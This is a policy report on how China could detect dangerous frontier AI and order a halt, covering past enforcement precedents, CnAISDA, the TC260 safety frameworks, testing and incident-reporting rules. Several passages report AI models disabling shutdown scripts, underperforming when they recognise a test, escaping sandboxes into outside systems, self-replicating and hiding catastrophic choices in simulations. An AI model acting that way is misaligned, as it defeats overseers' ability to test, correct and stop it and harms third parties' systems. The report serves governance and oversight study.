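| Human-like AI, 2026 | Product feature | Large platforms and smaller apps | Domestic: emotional dependence | Companies can file and return |

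Companies obeyed quickly when they needed official approval to reach customers or investors. This dependence mattered more than the number of companies involved. Thousands of game studios obeyed as completely as Ant did, because none of them could sell a new game without a licence. Miners needed only electricity and an internet connection, and many got both without permission.

The halts also tended to end when officials had what they wanted. Chatbot companies and game studios got their approvals within a year, once the new rules or the new office were in place. The two longest bans, on making gene-edited babies and mining bitcoin, cover activities for which officials saw little legitimate use. A frontier model would be more like the chatbots and games, so a halt that followed these precedents would probably last until the CAC or another body had written rules for such models.

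Beijing was not responding to a foreign government's request or to another country stopping first in any of these cases. Gene editing comes closest, since foreign scientists helped cause the outcry, but He Jiankui had also broken China's own rules and embarrassed its government. The cases are evidence of how Beijing enforces its own decisions, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would keep an agreement with another country.

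### What would carry over to AI developers

A few large AI developers would be easier to stop than the miners. Like Ant, they are well known and need the state's approval for much of their business, so an instruction from China's top leaders could probably work on them as fast as it did on Ant.

AI developers would find it harder than bitcoin miners to hide in small sites. A bitcoin machine works alone and draws about as much power as an electric oven, so a miner can put fifty of them in a barn beside a small hydropower station. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws as much power as about 4,000 mining machines, and it normally has to be in one place because its chips constantly exchange data over very fast connections. Researchers have trained much smaller models across distant sites over the internet, so frontier training could become easier to hide.

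Officials would find it harder, however, to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Mining machines can do almost nothing except mine, so an inspector who finds a room full of them needs no further proof. But the same Nvidia or Huawei chips can train a frontier model, fine-tune a small one or run a chatbot. The 2021 notice required officials to protect cloud computing from the mining crackdown, but frontier training takes place in the data centres they were supposed to protect.

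Shanghai's pledges would be more useful for halting AI development than cutting off the power. A city could require each data-centre operator to report customers who use more than a set number of chips together, and punish false reports. The operator can see how many chips a customer rents and how heavily it uses them, although it may not see what they are computing. This would work less well with Alibaba or ByteDance, which would be reporting on themselves.

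Local officials could also obstruct a halt. Provinces had courted cryptocurrency miners for years before the central government made the ban part of their energy assessments. Cities now subsidize AI in much the same way, and the national leadership wants AI used throughout the economy, whereas it considered mining nearly worthless. Closing a mining operation helped a mayor meet an energy target, but closing a leading AI company would mean giving up investment and prestige, so a mayor might wait to see whether Beijing was serious.

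The miners' move abroad is the part of this history most likely to recur, but an AI company would move differently. Miners had to ship their machines, whereas a developer can send its code to rented chips in another country within hours. Its engineers and managers can't move so easily, and Beijing has already stopped two founders of Manus from leaving. American limits on overseas computing now also block some moves abroad, which would become possible again if Washington lifted the limits during a Chinese halt.

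## What can China's AI safety association do?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, cannot order a developer to do anything. In each of China's past halts, the order came from a regulator, a ministry or the top leadership. An AI safety institute could help earlier by finding that a model is dangerous and telling the officials who can stop it, but CnAISDA has no known testing team of its own. Any influence it has comes from its leading members, several of whom advise the government and have warned publicly that AI could escape human control.

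### How it began

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. China attended and signed the summit's declaration. A year later, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. China was not among the network's ten founding members, although some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, suggests that China missed out at least partly because it had no institute of its own.

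By then, Chinese researchers were already discussing a national AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, gives the most detailed account. In July 2024 Party leaders set a goal of establishing an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai began setting up organisations that might become the national institute. A network allowed the government to include several of these organisations instead of choosing one.

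CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is "China's equivalent to the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" and represents China in talks with foreign institutes, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an account by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which helped organise the launch.

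The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". It describes the organisation more accurately than "association" and puts development before safety. Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders reversed the order in English to appeal to foreign audiences. The Tsinghua account of the launch uses both orders. The Chinese word for safety, anquan, also means security, so Chinese officials can use it to refer to political stability as well as the risk of losing control of AI.

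The founding document also differs between languages. The English version calls for countries to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds, which would be more useful for designing a trigger for a pause. Both versions say the international community should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. That could include halting a model's release, and perhaps its use inside the company that made it, but neither version mentions stopping training.

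### Members and leading figures

CnAISDA lists eight member institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation; and
- two institutes under MIIT: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

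The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. DigiChina found that, at the launch, the association's website listed ten experts but no director, and several of its links did not work.

Three people from Tsinghua have done the most to raise CnAISDA's public profile. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan, a policy scholar, advises the State Council and heads the institute that helped organise the launch. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented CnAISDA to foreign readers in a South China Morning Post article, though CnAISDA's website did not list her as a member.

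CnAISDA's tie to the government is real but poorly defined. The Tsinghua account and Fu's article both mention government support without naming a ministry. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the NDRC, became the first official to confirm this support publicly, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. His NDRC role fits what Sheehan heard from his contacts, that CnAISDA is under the NDRC. But no published law or decision gives CnAISDA duties or powers.

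### How it compares with foreign institutes

The table compares CnAISDA with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

| | CnAISDA | UK institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Network of existing institutions; no clear sign that it is a government office | Government body | Part of the Commerce Department, but not a regulator |
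| Staff and budget | No separate staff or budget known | Over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year (about $68 million), as of 2025 | Government staff, with calls for much more funding |
| Access to unreleased models | None publicly known | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
| Its own testing | None known; some members test models | Yes, including cyber and biological risks | Yes |
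| Power over a stop | Members can advise | Can advise but not order | Can recommend but not order |

The British and American institutes could not order a pause either. CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI does not control when models are released, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release.

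CAISI has also had trouble with its own government. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while they carried out the new order. When Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, it used the Commerce Department's export-control powers.

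CnAISDA's main disadvantage is that it is less likely than the British and American institutes to learn of a danger. Their testers may see a model before its release and can tell a minister or a security agency about it. No one at CnAISDA is known to have that job. Asia Society reports that CnAISDA seems to have good relations with leading Chinese developers, but its experts do not appear to work as closely with them as CAISI's do with American companies.

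Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad and that it does not test frontier models. Later publications agree but do not independently confirm this. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written by the same three authors for AI Frontiers in October 2025, repeats the finding and adds that CnAISDA still had no Chinese-language website. The mid-2026 Asia Society briefing cites their Carnegie paper on this point. CnAISDA could have begun some testing without announcing it, although an organisation set up to impress foreign institutes would have little reason to keep that secret.

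### What its members have said about risk

Some of CnAISDA's leading members are more worried about AI than its cautiously worded founding document suggests. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation, signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

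Yao is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Their statement from Venice in September 2024 called on governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, including by registering models and agreeing on tripwires, or warning signs that would prompt action. In July 2025 Yao, Xue and Fu all signed the next statement, the "Shanghai Consensus", which warned of growing evidence that future systems may deceive humans and escape their control. According to Concordia AI, its main requests were for safety assurances from developers, verifiable global red lines, and research into systems that are safe by design.

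Red lines of this kind could lead to a pause if a model crossed one. But the signatories spoke for themselves and could not commit the Chinese government or any developer. They also disagree with some foreign colleagues about what is dangerous. In her article on the launch, Fu defended open models against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that publishing the weights of ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that open models might be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. If officials followed her advice, there would be more models that they could not recall.

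### Do China's leaders listen?

The best argument for CnAISDA's importance is that its members can reach people with the power to order a halt. Xue advises the State Council and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. According to Asia Society, the foreign ministry has few AI specialists of its own, so it relies heavily on his institute. Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. In July 2025, Yao and several foreign guests met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. If Xue or Yao believed that a model was about to cause a disaster, he could probably get a senior official to listen within days.

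However, they had most of this access before CnAISDA existed. Xue was already leading work on AI ethics for the science ministry in 2021. The association may have raised their standing, and it gives foreign institutes an obvious Chinese group to contact, but Xue would not need it to warn the State Council.

Singer and colleagues also see signs that the group has influenced how China's leaders talk about AI. In April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. That wording resembles the language on early warning in the group's founding document.

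The evidence for a direct link is thin. The expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. At the Shanghai conference that July, Zheng warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control, so he may have raised similar concerns with the Politburo himself. Party leaders set their goal of supervising AI safety seven months before CnAISDA launched.

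The leadership's language has grown stronger since. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the 2026 conference, reports that a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". On 16 November the Party journal Qiushi warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). CnAISDA's members may have helped make such warnings respectable in China, though foreign scientists and the models' progress did too. So far, none of these statements has led to CnAISDA getting a budget or a right to inspect models.

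### Members who want growth

Some of the association's members would find it awkward to recommend a halt. CCID promotes industrial development and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising member and suggest that the founders may have included it to balance the safety experts. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI both develop AI models and study their risks. A halt to all frontier training could therefore affect members' own work, and a halt at one company could help a member that competes with it.

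The speakers at the Paris launch showed a similar mix. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who co-founded the developer Zhipu, said the ultimate goal of large-model research was to teach machines to think like humans, and also called for safety strategies at several levels. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, said security should create an environment for innovation and not be an excuse to sacrifice development. A committee of such people might well support safety tests but would probably find it hard to agree on a pause.

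The association's most worried members are also a minority in Chinese AI policy more widely. At the 2026 WAIC conference in Shanghai, people close to China's regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, that officials still mainly understand safety as security and control of information (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). He found that developers rarely made loss of control a priority, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. He expects proposals based on loss-of-control scenarios to gain little support, and thinks proposals to stop criminals or terrorists from misusing AI have better prospects.

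### Has a new world organisation replaced it?

CnAISDA held its first large event since Paris at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit that autumn, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO is based in Shanghai, and its members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia and South Africa. No major Western democracy has joined, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*.

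WAICO has the political backing that CnAISDA lacks. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China, UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and Xi called its creation "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. At the same conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Graylin considered WAICO the conference's main institutional development. AI Frontiers had already observed in 2025 that China's AI diplomacy was increasingly focused on spreading the technology to other countries. This supports the view that WAICO has displaced CnAISDA.

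But WAICO and CnAISDA do different work. WAICO's members are states, and its agenda is mostly training, computing power and access to AI for poorer countries. CnAISDA brings together Chinese researchers to talk with foreign safety institutes about frontier risks. WAICO may have drawn the attention of China's leaders, and perhaps money, away from CnAISDA, but without taking over those talks. Triolo doesn't think CnAISDA has faded. He thinks China is deliberately building a network of specialised safety organisations that includes CnAISDA, and that foreigners are wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese institute.

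WAICO would be poorly suited to pausing frontier development. Its founding agreement says AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair", but WAICO is not known to have any power over developers, and most of its members have no frontier developers. The United States, home to China's main competitors, is not a member. A contributor to a discussion published by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, suggests WAICO could make models safer by encouraging more rigorous testing. That would be useful even without a pause, and it might eventually help countries agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

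### Its standing in late 2026

Little of CnAISDA's work since July 2025 is on the public record, and most of what is took place at two conferences. At the first, in Shanghai, it ran a three-hour session on development and safety, which Concordia AI describes as the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the scientists best known for warning about AI, took part. The organisers also released updated voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies.

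The second was a closed-door evening meeting on 18 July 2026, during the next conference. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao named three risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Speakers presented work from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory on safety benchmarks and on grading how well organisations manage AI safety. Since the work came from those institutions, the meeting is not evidence that CnAISDA had begun testing models itself.

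The private evening meeting was less prominent than a main session, but it may have allowed franker discussion. According to the account of the meeting, CnAISDA will advance research on evaluating frontier AI, promote safety standards and strengthen its exchanges with foreign institutes. The account does not mention a staff, a budget or a plan to examine unreleased models. No major activity under CnAISDA's name has become public since then.

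American policy has also limited what CnAISDA can do abroad. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts technology exports to the organisations it names. The listing probably makes American researchers more cautious about working with BAAI, although it does not forbid conversation. According to Asia Society, officials from CAISI and other US agencies had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community as of mid-2026.

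By November 2026, the US and Chinese governments had set up a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents, which Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* discusses. CnAISDA could contribute to either, since the Chinese side will need people who understand frontier models, but there is no public sign that it has a role. The Asia Society briefing predicted that the talks might push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few members of the network and give them more authority. In that case, the chosen institutes would become China's real counterpart to CAISI, and CnAISDA might remain mainly a place for experts to meet.

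## Who in China would detect a danger and raise the alarm?

The developer would probably be the first to see a dangerous capability in a new model, because CnAISDA has no known testing team and the CAC's filing tests check mainly for unacceptable content. Someone at the company would then have to recognise the danger and report it, officials would have to understand the report and pass it to their superiors, and a person with authority would have to give an order. China has a fast system for reporting damage that has already happened, but no known rule requires a company to test for dangerous capabilities or report the results to anyone.

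### What officials think could go wrong

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, one each September since 2024. The framework's warnings about loss of control have become less hypothetical with each version.

The framework's 2024 version says that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and that a contest with humans for control cannot be ruled out. The 2025 version adds that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to CNA. It also makes "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles. In a commentary on the CAC's website, experts tied that principle to risks that threaten human survival.

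Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version of the framework to a declaration and the 2025 version to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, including kill switches and a way to roll a model back to an earlier version.

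TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, after preparing it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn by themselves and recursively improve, and raises the question of whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control.

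A box in the same document describes cases from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others detected that they were being tested and hid what they could do. Still others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. These last cases closely resemble the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. The box names no developer, but Chinese officials probably learned of many of these cases from American companies' publications.

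TC260's framework gives officials little basis for stopping a training run. TC260 calls innovation the first priority and lists shared guidelines on catastrophic risk as something to research. It grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely it is deployed. The scale has five levels, according to a column in OhmyNews. TC260 also counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as an inherent safety risk of AI, so an official who wanted faster development could cite the same document.

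Loss of control is also poorly defined. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese-language literature. An official who received a report that a model had ignored one shutdown command would have little guidance on whether that counted as loss of control.

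None of the three versions is binding. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes the latest as a yardstick regulators can use to judge a company. TC260 can turn parts of it into standards. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft map of 24 current and future standards, including a proposed guide to guardrails against loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* could not establish whether anyone was writing that guide.

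### Who tests Chinese models?

Officials admit there is too little testing. When the third version came out, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). He did not list tests for help with weapons or escape from human control. In the same report, an official at a CAC research institute described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Such a system could catch a company that falsified its results about a danger, but only if the tests covered that danger.

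The most developed public tests for severe risks come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and build on the framework of yellow and red lines that it wrote with Concordia AI. As a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protections and oversight before continuing. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology when it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework pairs this red line with standard question sets, including WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, according to Zhang and colleagues. It also recommends predicting a model's abilities before training begins by extrapolating from smaller models.

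These question sets are useful for early warning but are weak grounds for a halt. They test what a model knows, while the red line concerns whether the model could help someone with little training do something they otherwise couldn't. To measure that, researchers give one group the model and another group ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how far each gets. Such experiments take much longer than running a question set.

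The laboratory published its first full results in July 2025. It tested leading Chinese and foreign models in seven areas:

- cyberattack;
- biological and chemical weapons;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- uncontrolled AI research and development;
- strategic deception;
- self-replication; and
- collusion between AI systems.

No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were also in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry too.

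Chinese developers have released several generations of models since July 2025, so the results from that summer are weak evidence about Kimi K3 or Qwen4. In February 2026 the laboratory published an updated report with harder cyber scenarios and a test of whether models could copy themselves with limited resources.

Chinese researchers have also disagreed about when a model crosses a red line. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University gave two open-weight models software tools and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in half the trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. The team announced that AI had passed the red line for self-replication. Seven months later, the Shanghai laboratory found that no model had passed that line.

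The two teams used different tests and thresholds. The Fudan models had instructions to replicate and faced no serious security, so their success did not show that they could escape from a company. If a regulator had promised to halt training at "the red line for self-replication", Alibaba and its critics could have cited different teams' findings on whether a model had crossed it.

A third test looked at how models behave without harmful instructions. Researchers linked to Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute put 12 leading models through 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Concordia AI reports that many of the models chose catastrophic actions by themselves and then tried to hide them, and that models with stronger reasoning were often riskier. Because the crises were simulated, the study is better evidence that models can behave this way than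 of how often they would in real use.

Companies also test, but rarely publish their results. A survey of more than 40 policy documents, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that American developers define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese developers acknowledged the practice but, as of 2025, had not adopted it systematically. Recent models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent have weaker cyber skills, which suggests that these companies now measure at least those skills.

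Foreign testers can also raise an alarm, as they did in August 2026 over Kimi K3's escape from a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. Outsiders can examine a model without the developer's permission once its weights are public. By then it is too late to recall the model, but a warning could still affect its successor.

### What have the companies promised?

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined Western developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a set of voluntary commitments. The signatories, now 20, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

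None of the three Chinese signatories has published the safety framework it promised, according to Zhang and colleagues. Companies elsewhere have also failed to do so, and eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing by December 2025. A company may have unpublished thresholds, but outsiders who don't know what they are can't tell whether a model has crossed one.

More Chinese developers have signed domestic pledges. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and MiniMax, endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body. They promised to maintain safety teams, assess models before release and keep testing them throughout their lifecycle. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, asked them for details of their teams and test data by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI took the request as a sign that the organisers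 were serious, although CAICT wanted the information to compile good practices and could not punish a company that ignored it.

The domestic commitments emphasize thresholds for severe risk less than the Seoul ones do. An updated version in July 2025 called for signatories to do more to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five companies signed for the first time. A company could thoroughly test a dangerous model and keep training it while still meeting every domestic pledge.

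Few Chinese companies have published evidence of the tests they promised. Concordia AI, in a survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had released results from risk evaluations. More recently, the American testing organisation METR counted twelve companies worldwide that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, none of them Chinese. These policies set out what a company will do when a model reaches certain dangerous abilities.

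### Who has to be told?

Since February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan has listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases, animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial irregularities. The plan, which replaced one from 2005, explains how the state prepares for and responds to disasters.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which they define as events that might kill dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. The plan only partly supports this, because AI is one item on a long and varied list and its inclusion doesn't show what kind of accident the drafters had in mind. The government also has no obvious way to do the monitoring. China's earthquake agency has its own sensors, but the first signs of a dangerous model would be in a company's test records.

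TC260 gave more detail in an emergency guide for generative AI services, which it released in draft in December 2024 and in final form in September 2025. The guide takes its ten types of incident from a general cybersecurity standard:

1. malicious programs;
2. network attacks;
3. data security incidents;
4. harmful content;
5. equipment failures;
6. breaches of operating rules;
7. security weaknesses;
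8. abnormal behaviour, such as unusual network traffic;
9. natural disasters and other events beyond anyone's control; and
10. other incidents.

A model that attacked another company's servers would fit the second type. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, but had not yet done so, would not clearly fit any type, except perhaps the seventh or the last.

The guide sets out steps for a service that people already use, following the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law. During prevention and preparedness, the provider writes plans and trains staff. During monitoring and early warning, it watches the model's inputs and outputs, preferably with automatic tools. In the response phase it contains the problem, and in the recovery phase it repairs the damage and reviews its own performance.

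The guide also has four levels of severity, but it is only a recommendation and places no legal duty on providers. Binding duties come from the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and use a similar scale. The table shows the duties of an ordinary network operator, a category that includes most AI developers. Financial loss is only one of several criteria that can place an incident at each level.

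| Level | Direct losses that qualify | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | 100 million yuan (about $15 million) | To the provincial CAC within four hours; it must tell the national CAC within one more |
| Major | 20 million yuan | The same |
| Relatively major | 5 million yuan | To the provincial CAC within four hours |
| Ordinary | Less than 5 million yuan | None under these measures |

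Operators of critical infrastructure have only one hour to report an incident. Regulators may be lenient with a company that had reasonable safeguards and reported on time, which gives managers some reason to be honest. Anyone can also report an incident to a CAC hotline, so an engineer could report one that his managers wanted to hide, at some risk to his career.

Suppose a developer in Beijing tells an unreleased model to improve its score on a coding test, and the model escapes its sandbox. It enters a hospital's network and disables the booking system, causing losses of 30 million yuan. The company has four hours to tell the Beijing office of the CAC, which then has one hour to tell the national office. China's top leaders could hear about it the same day.

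Now suppose an engineer notices the model testing the limits of its sandbox and stops it in time. The model is just as capable, but it has harmed nobody, so the company probably has no incident to report. It can strengthen the sandbox and continue training without telling anyone outside the company about a warning that came early enough to be useful.

### What happens after an alarm?

Once officials know about a danger, the system can act quickly. The best recent example is the restrictions on the OpenClaw agent in early 2026. In February, the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that the agent's permissions were unclear and that an attacker might take it over. In March, CNCERT, the cybersecurity emergency centre, warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The notices to state offices and banks went out the same month.

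Technical bodies whose job is to look for faults in software issued the warnings about OpenClaw, a program that anyone could download and test. If a company kept a model to itself, no such body would have the job of checking it, and outsiders could not download and test it.

The finding on Kimi K3 led to less visible action. CNA reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside them. She may have meant Kimi K3, OpenAI's agents or both. No public order to Moonshot followed, and by November the company had released a stronger model, K3.1 Pro. Officials may have spoken to Moonshot privately, which could explain its decision to weaken the cyber skills of newer models. Fear of the planned export controls may also explain that decision.

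During a disaster or accident, the Emergency Response Law also lets governments suspend production and business activities that could make it worse. If a model had caused serious damage and was still running, officials could plausibly use this power to shut down the cluster and stop the developer from training more. Nobody is known to have applied the law in this way. It would be much harder to use after a worrying test, because the power applies once the disaster has occurred.

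In his article warning about American models, state security minister Chen Yixin also called for better risk warnings and an AI safety supervision platform, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He did not say who would run the platform or whether developers would have to give it their test results.

### Would mandatory safety policies supply the trigger?

Zhang and colleagues propose that the CAC require a frontier safety policy from every frontier developer, to get warnings before anyone is hurt. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and others have followed the same pattern. The company must take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. For example, a company might commit to protect a model's weights more strictly once the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

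The proposal would add two requirements to the CAC's filing. A developer would have to submit a policy that names several dangerous abilities that its current model lacks and the precautions it would take if a model developed each one. The developer would also have to test its current model for catastrophic risks, perhaps with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, and report the results. Regulators could set the thresholds for these precautions themselves or, as California does, let companies set them.

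This would be a fairly small change for the CAC, which can already delay a chatbot's release until the agency is satisfied with its answers. Officials would also learn much more about the most capable models.

The requirement to plan ahead is the most useful part for a pause. A developer filing this year's chatbot would have to state what it would do if next year's model were far more dangerous. Officials could then hold the company to that written promise.

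But the proposal would not by itself create a trigger for stopping development, because developers do not have to file a model until they prepare to offer it as a public service. Zhang and colleagues want developers to test at regular intervals throughout research and development, but the CAC could not use the filing to enforce that.

A company could also choose precautions well short of a halt, such as stronger filters or fewer users. The proposal includes suspending public and internal access to a critically dangerous model once an emergency has begun. It does not require a developer to stop training when a test result crosses a threshold, and it does not name an official who would receive the result and decide what to do.

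The test results might be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends on good tests, well-chosen thresholds and companies that keep their word, and that companies might underreport. A developer would have a strong reason to choose an easy test if it expected a bad result to delay its flagship model. Models could also distort the results, since the latest official framework describes some that deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. Inspectors with access to the model could reduce both problems, but the CAC would need staff who understood the model as well as the company's engineers do.

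Anthropic's experience supports making such policies compulsory. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that a pause by one developer achieves little while others continue. Zhang and colleagues conclude that voluntary promises may not last. A Chinese rule would at least apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot alike, so none would lose ground to the others by obeying.

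Regulators would have to add three things to turn the proposal into a trigger. These are tests at fixed points during training, a deadline for reporting a crossed threshold, and a rule that training stops until a named authority responds. Foreign rules contain some of these parts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes lighter tests at points that a developer can define by training compute. California requires companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

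China also has some parts of a system for reporting AI dangers. Its four-hour deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents is stricter than California's, and the Commerce Ministry's draft export rules define a frontier model by compute and size. The CAC could apply the deadline to dangerous test results, but it would first need a rule that covers models still in training, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts them. The mandatory standard on agent safety may offer an earlier opportunity, since its drafters could require tests for sandbox escape and resistance to shutdown during development. The CAC and TC260 have already described both dangers in public.

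## Would Beijing choose to halt its own developers?

Chinese regulators could write a rule requiring developers to stop training a model that fails a safety test, and China's leaders can already stop a company without such a rule. Neither will happen unless the leaders want it to. They have publicly warned that people could lose control of AI, but they are also pushing every industry to adopt it, and in September 2026 Beijing reacted coldly when American executives proposed slowing down.

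### What the leaders have said

At the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for warning and emergency systems. He also told officials to advance AI research, industry and applications and to "firmly retain the initiative" in the technology (Cowhig's translation of a later essay that quotes him).

In July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions (quoted in Lin and Chen, *From digital to embodied intelligence*, 2026). He also said that AI should "always remain under human control" (Reuters, carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo). According to the summary in Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026), he then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept"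 in AI, a complaint Beijing often makes about American export controls.

None of these remarks mentions slowing or stopping training. Xi could believe that better monitoring and reliable off switches are enough to keep AI under human control.

The most detailed account of the risks from a senior official is the essay that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published on 13 September 2026 in the CAC's magazine. Chen named six risks, listed here in the order given by the Chinese financial site JRJ:

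1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
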